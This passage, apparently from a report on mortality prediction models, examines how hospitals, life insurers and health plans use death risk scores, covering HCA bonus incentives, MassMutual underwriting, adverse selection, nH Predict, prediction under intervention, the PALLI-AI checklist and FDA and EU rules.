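Another team in the same hospital system built a tool for finding such patients. According to *From Prognosis to Purpose*, by Andrabi, Ikezuagu and colleagues, the system set up a workgroup in 2022 to "reduce observed mortalities (increase hospice discharges)". It first made doctors answer the surprise question for every admission, but the resulting list was too long to use. The team then created a daily report of recently admitted patients with any of 13 conditions common near the end of life, such as malnutrition, pressure sores and high blood sodium.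 The report uses rules rather than machine learning.

The team judged the rules by whether they picked out patients who died in hospital or left for hospice. Of the 2023 patients with high sodium, 19.3% died in hospital and 25.3% went to hospice. According to the slides, the report aims to match treatment to the patient's wishes within 72 hours and to lower the mortality index. Hospice care for a patient who wants it serves both aims, but continuing to treat a dying patient who wants treatment serves only the first. A hospital that tracks only the index will count her choice as a failure.

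### Savings from flags

Conversations about dying can also save money. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) compared the cost of care for patients in the 2019 Pennsylvania trial who had died. Average spending in the last six months of life was about $378 a day for patients seen after the messages began and $450 for those seen before. After adjustment, the difference was $75 a day, or nearly $14,000 per patient. Most of the difference came from lower spending on cancer drugs and outpatient visits.

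The saving depends on the same kind of uncertain adjustment as the trial's finding on late chemotherapy. The analysis also covers only people who died. If a conversation led a patient to stop a drug that was keeping her alive, she would die sooner, her care would cost less, and the difference would appear as a saving. Nothing suggests that this happened often, but data on spending among people who died cannot rule it out.

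The hospital also may not keep the savings. When an insurer pays for each treatment, a clinic that gives less chemotherapy earns less, and the savings go to the insurer and to patients who pay part of the bill. A hospital gains when it has agreed to care for a group of patients at a fixed price, or when it can use the bed or clinic slot for someone else.

Reducing readmissions benefits hospitals more directly, because Medicare cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. *Mayo Clinic & Bayesian Health Co-Develop AI-Powered Solution to Expand Palliative Care* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic and a software company are turning Mayo's palliative care tool into a product. They promote it with a 25% fall in readmissions within 60 days in the trial, a finding that the trial's researchers had called exploratory.

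Such savings do not extend to most of the money spent on people who die, which is about a quarter of Medicare's budget, because models can identify very few hopeless cases in advance. Einav, Finkelstein, Mullainathan and Obermeyer reported in *Science* in 2018 that, when they trained a machine learning model on Medicare claims, people with a predicted risk of death above 50% accounted for less than 5% of spending. Most of the money that looks wasted afterwards went to people who had a reasonable chance of living at the time.

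### Reports of pressure at HCA

HCA Healthcare, a for-profit company with about 190 hospitals, links its executives' pay to a mortality index. According to its 2026 proxy statement to shareholders, the index accounted for 3% of the 2025 target bonus, within the 20% that depended on quality and patient care. This part of the bonus paid nothing at an index of 1.00, the full amount at 0.85 and double at 0.70 or below. The actual index was 0.613.

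The index accounted for roughly $166,000 of the chief executive's $5.4 million total award. His target bonus was about $2.8 million, and the index was a small part of his pay because 80% of the bonus depended on profit. HCA calculates the index with Premier's method, which counts patients discharged to hospice as survivors, according to Cassel. The company kept the same weight for complications and mortality in its 2026 plan (*HCA details 2026 exec bonus plan; longtime board member to retire*, Becker's Hospital Review).

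In June 2023 NBC News published interviews with 27 doctors and six nurses, all current or former staff at 16 HCA hospitals. All of them said the hospitals pushed palliative and hospice care to improve figures such as deaths in hospital and length of stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics* summarises the investigation. Staff at two hospitals described an algorithm, the "vulnerability index", that identified the patients most likely to die soon, who then became candidates for palliative care. An internal document suggested considering palliative care for patients with a long stay, which costs the hospital money but isn't a symptom.

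HCA denied the claims. Its spokesman said that care in its hospitals is based on doctors' independent judgment and that paying leaders for quality is the right thing to do. He also said that NBC had refused to help HCA get patients' permission to discuss their cases. He declined to comment to NBC on the algorithm.

The Service Employees International Union, which represents health workers and has often clashed with HCA over staffing, published its own analysis of Medicare claims on the same day. According to Healthcare Dive (2023), the union found that the share of HCA patients transferred to hospice rose by more than half between 2017 and 2021, to nearly 40% above the national average. The union also found that 18% of patients transferred in 2021 died the same day, up from 7% in 2017 and more than double the national figure.

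A higher transfer rate could mean that HCA's hospitals offer hospice to more people who want it. The same-day deaths are harder to explain that way, since hospice can do little in a few hours that a good ward could not. The pandemic may account for some of them, because many patients in 2020 and 2021 deteriorated very fast. The union also relied on a lawsuit by a former surgery chief, who dropped it after the government declined to join. HCA called the report propaganda.

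If the hospices are right, the pressure is not confined to one company. The National Hospice and Palliative Care Organization (NHPCO), the hospices' trade body, declined to comment on HCA. But it wrote in *Debunking Hospice Myths Propagated by Recent News Story* (2023) that it had already raised concerns with regulators about hospitals pressing hospices to admit patients in their last hours.

A list of patients likely to die can help a palliative care team find people in distress. The same list can help a manager find patients whose deaths could still be kept out of the hospital's mortality figures if the patients moved to hospice first. The evidence here does not show that a mortality model sent anyone to hospice against their wishes.

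### How a life insurer uses a mortality score

A life insurer's interest in the prediction is more obvious, because it sells cover against death. If a customer has a 0.1% chance of dying in the coming year, $500,000 of cover for that year costs the insurer $500 on average, before expenses and profit. At 0.2% it costs $1,000. Insurers charge everyone of the same age in a risk class the same price.

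An insurer can price policies without knowing which customers will die. If it sells to 10,000 people with a true 0.1% risk of death, about ten will die and the premiums will cover the claims. Reading a probability as a frequency in a group is therefore enough for an insurer, although it raises hard questions for a patient. Each applicant still gets a single price, and another insurer's equally good model might have given her a different one.

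MassMutual, a large American insurer, has published an unusually full account of its model in *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier et al., 2019). Underwriting means assessing an applicant and deciding whether to offer cover and at what price. Maier and colleagues trained the model on the company's past applications, which recorded health, behaviour and finances, and on the applicants' later deaths.

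Most past applicants are still alive, and the company has followed some for fifteen years and others for one. A model that predicted "died or survived" would have to throw much of this information away. MassMutual therefore used a survival model, which learns from each person for as long as the company has followed her. It used a random survival forest, a set of decision trees that each divide past applicants into small groups. In each group, the computer goes through the years and divides the deaths in each year by the number of people still under observation. The sum of these fractions up to year t is the cumulative hazard H(t), and

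chance of surviving to year t = e^(−H(t))

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people, 2 die in the first year and 4 of the remaining 1,998 die in the second. The cumulative hazard over the two years, H(2), is about 0.003, and the chance of surviving both years is about 99.7%. The forest repeats this calculation with many different trees and averages the results for each applicant, and the company turns the average into a score.

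In the company's own comparison, the score did 6% better than its traditional underwriting, measured by claims. This suggests that human underwriters were already doing the job fairly well. Much of the gain is in speed and labour, and Maier and colleagues report savings of millions of dollars in running costs.

Insurers also waive medical examinations to save time. Traditionally, applicants give blood and urine samples and wait several weeks for an offer, and some lose interest. Many insurers now run a model on information they can collect quickly, such as the application form, prescription records and driving record. Applicants with a low enough risk score get an offer right away. The rest take the examination or go to a human underwriter, so a high score usually leads to more scrutiny rather than immediate refusal.

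Without the samples, an insurer cannot tell whether an applicant has lied about smoking. Insurers commonly guard against this by sending some low-risk applicants, chosen at random, for the examination anyway. Like the patients whom Liley and colleagues would leave unscored, these applicants show what the model is missing.

Insurers have one advantage over hospitals because the prices they charge seldom affect when people die, so their records contain few deaths that an earlier prediction helped to cause. But their data has a gap, because they may not have followed the people they turned away or priced out.

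### Customers who know their own risk

Insurers worry that a customer may have a better prediction than they do. People who expect to claim then buy more cover than others, which economists call adverse selection.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with $100,000 of cover for one year. Of these, 900 have a 0.1% risk of dying and 100 have a 1% risk, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. It expects 1.9 deaths and charges everyone $190. Then the 100 high-risk customers learn their risk and triple their cover:

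| Situation | Price per $100,000 that covers the claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows their own risk | $190 |
| High-risk customers triple their cover | $325 |
| Half of the low-risk customers then leave | $460 |

Covering a low-risk customer costs the insurer only $100, so each premium increase gives more low-risk customers a reason to leave. In the extreme case, only the high-risk customers remain. An accurate model available to the public but not to insurers could start this process.

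Economists disagree about how often people who expect to die sooner buy more life insurance. In 1999 John Cawley and Tomas Philipson found that insured Americans died at lower rates than uninsured ones and that larger policies cost less per dollar of cover, the reverse of what the theory of adverse selection predicts. In 2009 Daifeng He studied people who had a new chance to buy and found that those who died within 12 years were 19% more likely to have bought cover than those who survived. Insurers' checks on applicants may hide some adverse selection in Cawley and Philipson's data.

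In 2010 Oster and colleagues reported that people who carried the gene for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance. Most mortality predictions are much less precise than a test for Huntington's, and they probably give people much less reason to act.

### Accurate prices or a shared pool

The argument for accurate pricing starts from adverse selection. If insurers may not use what customers know, low-risk people overpay and leave, and eventually everyone has less cover. Accurate prices also let a healthy person on a modest income buy cover she could not afford at the average price. A fast and accurate model may also help some people with an illness, because an insurer that can tell a well-controlled diabetic from a poorly controlled one doesn't have to charge both as if they were the higher risk.

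Supporters of pooling reply that people buy insurance because they do not know what will happen to them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that people can no longer share a risk if they learn who will be affected before they can insure themselves. If insurers could predict deaths perfectly, a year's cover would cost nothing for those who will live and the full $500,000 for those who will die, so nobody would have any insurance. No model is close to this accurate, but each improvement in accuracy moves a little of the cost from the group to the people most likely to die, many of whom did nothing to raise their risk.

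The objection is stronger because of the data these models can use. life2vec predicted deaths moderately well without any health records, and an insurer that priced on income and address would charge poorer people more for being poor. The price would be accurate, because their risk is higher, but a calibration check cannot show whether it is fair.

Societies let insurers use some facts that predict death to set premiums, but not others. Women live longer than men, but since December 2012 insurers in the European Union have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums, after the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this. Insurers still price by age and smoking almost everywhere. The case for charging everyone the same premium seems strongest for traits people cannot change and for cover they cannot reasonably go without. The case for pricing by risk is stronger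 when customers can freely choose a very large policy shortly after getting bad news about their health, because of adverse selection.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado regulates insurers' use of data and predictive models more strictly than most US states do. A 2021 law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Outside data includes information such as credit histories, purchases and social media, but not traditional medical questionnaires.

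Unfair discrimination under the law includes using a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that characteristic, if the outcome goes beyond what the insurer's expected losses and costs reasonably justify. A life insurer could therefore defend using a score to charge one group more by showing that people in that group die at a higher rate. The defense would be weaker if the score exaggerated the difference.

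Colorado has applied detailed rules to life insurers under this law since November 2023. They must keep an inventory of their models, make senior managers responsible for them, test for unfair results and report to the regulator. The state extended the rules to car and health insurers in October 2025. Most life insurers do not ask applicants their race, so a draft the regulator published in 2023 on how to test would have them estimate it from names and addresses.

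Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk but not banned. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. An insurer must assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and a person affected by a decision can ask the insurer to explain the system's part in it.

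These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU legislators have since agreed that the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection law, including the ruling on credit scores, which fits automated insurance pricing more closely than reminders to oncologists.

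### Health insurers

Health insurers have less use for mortality scores in setting prices. Since 2014, American insurers selling to individuals and small employers have been allowed to vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size. Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, cannot charge members more for being ill.

Private Medicare plans can gain from knowing which members are likely to die soon. Medicare pays a plan a fixed monthly amount for each member. When a member enters hospice, the government's Medicare programme pays for the hospice care and stops most of the monthly payment to the plan, which no longer has to pay for expensive treatment in the last months of the member's life. This gives the plan a reason to find members near death and tell them about hospice, whether or not it also wants to help them. Some plans paid for hospice themselves in a trial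 that ran from 2021 to the end of 2024. There are few well-documented examples of health insurers using death predictions, and the incentive is not evidence that plans act on it.

nH Predict, the best-known disputed tool, estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The tool, from a company that UnitedHealth owns, compares her with past patients and does not predict death. Families of two deceased members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth's Medicare plans used the estimate to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so this is not the error rate for all denials.

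UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. A length-of-stay estimate can contribute to a death if a frail person loses care too early, but it is not a prediction of death.

Medicare's rules cover both kinds of prediction. Since January 2024, private Medicare plans have had to follow the government programme's basic coverage criteria and judge medical necessity from the patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable professional must review the decision.

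In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care because of that prediction alone. The plan has to look at her current condition first. By the same reasoning, a plan could not refuse a member treatment only because a model gave her a high risk of dying. The agency proposed more specific rules on AI in November 2024, but left them out of the final rules in April 2025.

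## What the patient's interests require

Medicare bars plans from ending care because of a prediction alone, but that rule does not cover how to use predictions well. One workable standard is that using a model serves a patient's interests if it brings her care closer to what she would choose if well informed. Whether it does depends on the risk threshold, the message, who sees it and what they do next, so the same model can serve patients in one hospital and work against them in another.

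A well-informed patient understands the likely outcomes of each treatment available to her and how uncertain those outcomes are. Patients disagree about the value of living longer and of having less treatment, so neither is a success in itself by this standard.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has a frank talk with her oncologist and still wants every treatment that might give her more time. If a model's prediction that she may die soon prompted the talk, the prediction served her interests, even if her choice worsens the hospital's figures on late chemotherapy or mortality. Doctors do not have to give her a treatment that cannot work, since she would have no reason to choose it if she understood that. Her interests alone also cannot settle who gets the last intensive care bed, because they conflict with another patient's. A hospital that refuses her a bed because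 it has to ration them should tell her so, and not claim that the refusal is for her own good.

The standard is harder to apply to a man who does not want to know his prognosis, because it seems to require that he hear it. But he can make an informed choice about whether to hear it. His doctor can explain that estimates exist, that some decisions depend on them and that he may name someone else to hear them. Without giving a number, the doctor can then ask what he most wants to avoid. He may still lose by not knowing, for example by accepting chemotherapy that he would have refused had he known how little it was likely to help, but he has chosen to take that risk.

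When a patient can no longer speak, her written instructions and the people who know her are the best evidence of what she would choose, and a mortality score adds nothing to that evidence. Some researchers propose software that would infer her wishes. *The PALLI-AI Framework* calls the danger of such software the "algorithmic surrogate" and cites a review in which the arguments against these tools outweighed those in favour. Software that finds a wish she recorded years ago is much less troubling, provided that staff check what it finds against the original note, because language models sometimes invent content.

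An inferred preference might still help a family that has no other evidence of the patient's wishes, but it should not override what the patient wrote or what the family knows. When there is little evidence of those wishes, a few more days of treatment usually keep open a choice that withdrawing life support would end.

### Predict what the decision turns on

A model should predict the outcome that would change the patient's mind. For a frail person with a broken hip, that may be the chance of walking again or living at home, more than the chance of surviving a year. Researchers in the Netherlands trained models on 74,396 hip fracture cases to predict death within 30 days, 90 days and one year. A critic replied that the decision about surgery depends far more on recovery and the patient's values. In their answer, *Reply regarding*, Dijkstra, Parsons and colleagues (2026) agree that a model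 that also predicted walking and independence would be ideal, but they do not yet have enough data to build one.

Hospitals would have to ask patients about walking, pain and daily life, and keep asking after they go home. That is expensive, and the sickest patients often drop out of the records first. Developers may instead use data the hospital already records, such as who received palliative care. A model trained on that label learns to predict who receives palliative care, and most people who need it never get it.

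The choice of label can greatly change which patients are flagged for extra help. In the algorithm that used past spending to estimate illness, correcting the label raised the share of Black patients among those flagged from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Dijkstra and colleagues defend their models by arguing that a predicted risk of death can start a conversation about what matters to the patient. That seems right, since the prediction only has to identify patients who should have that conversation. The defence is weaker when the patient and surgeon are deciding whether to operate, a decision the researchers also hope the models will inform.

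### Estimate the outcome with and without the treatment

A patient choosing a treatment needs to know how her prospects would differ with it and without it. An ordinary mortality model gives her one number, which assumes that doctors will treat her as they treated similar patients in the past. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". If treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, then for people with the recorded characteristics x:

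risk under current care = share treated × r₁(x) + share untreated × r₀(x)

r₁(x) is the risk of death if all similar patients had the treatment, and r₀(x) is the risk if none did. The man with the blood infection has a risk of 8% with antibiotics and 50% without. If 95% of similar patients had antibiotics, an ordinary model would put his risk at about 10%. A doctor who read that as "low risk" and sent him home untreated would raise his risk to 50%.

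This nearly happened with pneumonia. Researchers built a model to find patients who could safely stay at home, and it predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma. Earlier patients with asthma had done well because hospitals often gave them intensive care. Sending new patients with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept the risk low.

#### How to build the two estimates

Prediction under intervention means estimating r₁(x) and r₀(x) separately. Developers first specify the treatment, the alternative, when the choice is made and the period the prediction covers. They then collect records of who started and stopped the treatment and when, and of everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Finally, they adjust for the differences between treated and untreated patients, fit a model for each option and calculate both estimates for each new patient.

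A treatment-effect model estimates the difference r₀(x) − r₁(x) directly. This can be more reliable than subtracting one prediction from another, because small errors in the two predictions may add up to more than the benefit. Nobody can check the estimate for a single patient, but developers can group the patients in a randomised trial by predicted benefit and see whether treatment prevented more deaths in the groups predicted to benefit more.

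The adjustment is the hard part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients look identical in the records but half are frail, which nobody wrote down. Doctors can see the frailty and treat 80% of the sturdy patients but only 20% of the frail ones. The treatment does nothing:

| Patients | Died with treatment | Died without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy (500) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
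| Frail (500) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| All (1,000) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |

A model built without data on frailty would estimate that the useless treatment cuts the risk of death by 24 percentage points. If staff had recorded frailty, developers could correct this by weighting each patient by one divided by her chance of getting the care she got. Each treated frail patient would count as five people, and each treated sturdy patient as 1.25. The weighted death rate would then be 40% with or without treatment.

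More data cannot correct for a difference that nobody recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge or care worker whose decision depended on the person's demeanour. Doctors also rely on such impressions, such as when a patient struggles to get out of a chair.

Hidden differences between patients can also make a useful treatment look harmful. van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, developed on more than 400,000 people. For one woman, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she does not. This is probably because doctors prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so she would be unwise to stop taking them because of the prediction.

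Restricting the data to patients who had the same care does not solve the problem. In a review of 58 studies of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, every model was built on data from patients who had received it. The main aim of eleven of the studies was nevertheless to help doctors decide whether to start it. These models cannot show what would have happened to those patients without the machine.

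Adjusting for too many factors is also a mistake. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 once the model adjusted for other conditions, including lung diseases that smoking causes. That adjustment probably hid part of the harm from smoking. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but French policymakers almost left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

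#### How far the requirement reaches

Randomised trials avoid hidden differences between the groups they compare, but they are often small and exclude the frailest patients. Without a trial, developers have to assume that they recorded everything important. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* calls such assumptions untestable.

The work is harder still when decisions recur at every visit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tests models that cover repeated visits and several treatments. One earlier type of model gave inconsistent risks over time for blood pressure treatment, and a newer design corrected this. But the design that handles several treatments still assumes that developers already know what causes what.

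Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that any model without causal estimates may be futile or harmful. They argue that such a model is meant to predict an outcome, and that it can do so without showing what would change the outcome.

They are right about many uses, and van Geloven and colleagues also accept ordinary predictions for psychological support and care planning. The Pennsylvania model can reasonably be used to pick out patients for a talk without estimating what chemotherapy does for them. But if the talk turns to whether to stop chemotherapy, the oncologist needs that estimate, and the model's score doesn't provide it.

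### Add options without removing any

A flag may lead a hospital to offer a conversation, a specialist visit or closer monitoring, but it should never be the reason a patient loses a treatment she could otherwise have had. A mistaken offer takes some of her time and may distress her, but losing treatment because of a mistaken flag can kill her, and her death will then make the prediction look correct.

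Hospitals find it hard to keep to this because guidance tends to become routine. The Liverpool Care Pathway, a British framework for looking after people in their last days, was well intentioned, but hospitals applied it as a mandatory protocol and it contributed to harm. After an independent review, the health service replaced it with individual plans. The checklist in *The PALLI-AI Framework* therefore calls for a clinician to authorise any step that starts or ends such a pathway, and for staff to be able to reverse that step.

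A strict reading of that condition could rule out the automatic phone calls in Tennessee. That would be a mistake, because the calls only added an offer that patients could decline. A clinician's approval matters most when the default takes something away or is hard to undo.

Scarcity is a serious problem for the rule. A hospital with one free ECMO machine and two candidates has to refuse someone. Risk of death is the wrong score to use, even though a score may seem fairer than a doctor's instinct, because the patient at higher risk may also be the one who would gain more. A hospital that must ration should compare expected benefit, publish its rationing rule and let families challenge how it is applied.

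Limiting the length of a list raises a milder form of the problem. In Pennsylvania the weekly list stopped at six, so a seventh high-risk patient got no reminder. She lost nothing she already had, but clinics should make sure that an unflagged patient who asks for a conversation can get one as easily as a flagged patient.

### Test on patients, then watch what happens to treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues and van Geloven and colleagues both regard the cluster randomised trial as the best test of a model in use. The trial should measure what patients care about, including symptoms, quality of life and whether care matched their wishes, as well as deaths. Few studies do. In their review, Peerawong and colleagues found that only 2 of 15 studies measured quality of life with a dedicated questionnaire.

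*The PALLI-AI Framework* suggests that software could judge from clinical notes whether care matched patients' goals, which would make large trials cheaper. The software's judgments would depend on someone having asked each patient about their goals and recorded the answers properly. Researchers would still need to interview some patients and bereaved relatives to check those judgments.

Trials cost money and take years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that patients and practice may change so much that the model is out of date by the time the results arrive. *From algorithms to action* (2022) recommends models that predict under intervention where a cluster trial is impractical, because these models' effects on treatment decisions are easier to foresee. That is a reasonable second choice, but it brings back the problem of hidden differences.

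A hospital that plans to install a model can test its effects at lower cost by switching it on in clinics in random order, as the University of Pennsylvania did. It would learn more than Pennsylvania did if some clinics went without the model until the results were in. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to detect a modest change in deaths.

After the trial, the hospital should track flagged patients' treatment as well as the model's accuracy. It could count how many start chemotherapy, enter intensive care or have life support withdrawn, and how soon. If intensive care admissions fell by a third among flagged patients soon after launch, but not among similar unflagged patients, the hospital should have someone read the flagged patients' notes.

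A fall in chemotherapy may not reflect patients' wishes, and changes at the hospital other than the model could explain it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* adds that a match between the model's recommendation and the treatment given does not show that the model influenced the doctor, who might have chosen the same treatment without it. The hospital therefore needs to record what the patient wanted, what the model recommended, what the clinician decided and what treatment the patient received.

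### Who may see the score, and who may refuse it

If a score affects a patient's care, she should be able to find out that it exists, ask what it was and tell the hospital not to use it. Most patients say they want full information, and a patient who knows about the score can correct errors in the record behind it. An appointment letter could explain that the clinic uses software to estimate patients' risk of serious illness and death, that it uses these estimates to decide whom to invite for a talk about their care, and how to ask for more detail or opt out. A patient who prefers not to know would not have to ask for more.

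Some people would find even that letter frightening, and staff would have to answer their questions. Refusals could also make the model worse. If people who distrust hospitals opt out more often, later versions will have less data about them. Above all, a patient who opts out may never be asked what she wants. Hospitals can reduce that risk by also prompting this conversation at fixed points that don't depend on a score, such as the start of a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, as Dana-Farber does.

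Payers and life insurers should not receive the score. An organisation that pays for a patient's treatment saves money if she stops it, and a life insurer could charge her more. Sharing the score with either would also discourage people from taking part, because a patient who thought her oncologist's software sent information to her insurer would have good reason to opt out or not report her symptoms.

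A health plan could also use the score to find members whom no hospital has noticed and pay for their palliative care at home, but it can pay for that care on a doctor's referral without seeing a score. A life insurer might raise the problem of adverse selection, but it can still ask about the illness itself, which probably accounts for most of the risk.

Keeping scores from outside payers does not fully protect patients if the hospital itself benefits from shorter stays or a lower mortality index. The staff who manage those targets should not have a list of named patients likely to die.

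### The case for fewer conditions

Doctors already predict death, often badly, and nobody audits the predictions they keep to themselves. An oncologist may stop mentioning a clinical trial because she privately thinks a patient has two months left, and the patient cannot ask to see that estimate or refuse its use. A model with a known error rate may look like an improvement on this, and it seems odd to demand a randomised trial of the model when nobody demands one of doctors' own predictions.

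Delay also harms patients. Before the Pennsylvania messages began, most patients who died had no documented serious illness conversation, and the messages made such conversations much more common. If the clinics had needed to build a treatment-effect model and collect years of data on quality of life first, many more patients would have died without being asked what they wanted.

There is a strong argument for matching the conditions to what a flag can do. A flag that reminds doctors to talk with a patient could start with an ordinary mortality model, a staggered launch in random order, a notice to patients and a count of later treatment, none of which needs to take long. A score that doctors will consult before offering intensive care or withdrawing a ventilator should meet every condition before anyone uses it, because mistakes in these decisions are fatal and hard to detect.

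The comparison with doctors is a weaker argument for using scores in those decisions. A model can repeat the same error across a whole hospital group, while one doctor's pessimism affects her own patients and a colleague may disagree. Hospitals could also do more to improve human forecasts. If clinicians wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, the hospital could compare the two and find out which patients each gets wrong.

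### The PALLI-AI checklist and current rules

Three researchers at a hospital in Jerez, Spain, published the PALLI-AI checklist in September 2026. It has 22 items, each worded once for researchers reporting a study and once for developers building a tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers similar software in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. That guidance is not binding. It explains when software that advises health professionals escapes regulation as a device. The table compares both with the requirements above:

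| Requirement | PALLI-AI checklist | FDA conditions for escaping regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the decision turns on | Justify the target, and do not rely on survival or cost alone | State the intended use |
| Estimate outcomes with and without treatment | No item | None |
| Add options, never remove them | Guard against premature withdrawal, and have a clinician authorise pathways | Do not replace or direct the clinician's judgment |
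| Randomised test on patient outcomes | Validate on quality of life and goals of care, with no set study design | Describe the validation studies |
| Monitor treatment | Monitor accuracy and signs of hastened death | None |
| Let patients learn of the score and refuse it | Plan how to communicate a prognosis, with no item on refusal | None |
| Keep the score from payers | No item | None |

The checklist comes much closer to the patient's interests, but it is a proposal that nobody has to follow. No patients or relatives helped write it, which its authors call its most important limitation. They tried it on four published studies, including the Mayo Clinic's hospital trial. One item asks about safeguards against self-fulfilling predictions, and none of the studies to which it applied adequately reported one. The authors suspect that hospitals keep such details in internal files.

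The FDA asks mainly whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and reach her own decision. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as grounds for regulation. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new version drops that statement. The FDA still considers some of this software a device, but it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. It can reverse this policy later.

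One of the FDA's examples is similar to the models hospitals use. The agency would not enforce its device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. It would still regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action. The 180-day Pennsylvania model probably resembles the transplant software, provided that oncologists can find out how it works, which a text message with a patient's name would not tell them.

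The deterioration alerts at RWJBarnabas look more like devices that the FDA regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides for a public briefing, lists software as a device if it uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration. Models that predict death from a photograph of a face would probably also count as devices, because the FDA treats any image analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image.

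The FDA still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency has not defined a "time-critical" decision. It is therefore unclear whether a 30-day mortality score would be regulated. The FDA also counts software that advises patients or caregivers directly as a device, although it does not enforce the rules for all such software. A company may therefore face fewer obstacles if it shows a score only to the doctor.

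European Union data protection law comes closest to meeting the requirement about patients, since people can generally see a stored score and have some protection against fully automated decisions. That protection does not include a right to refuse a score that a doctor reads. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into regulatory classes, and developers who follow the checklist state their tool's class and name someone answerable for it.

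US policy may change soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argues that such models should be regulated, but not like commercial devices. The Pennsylvania and Stanford cancer models are of this kind.
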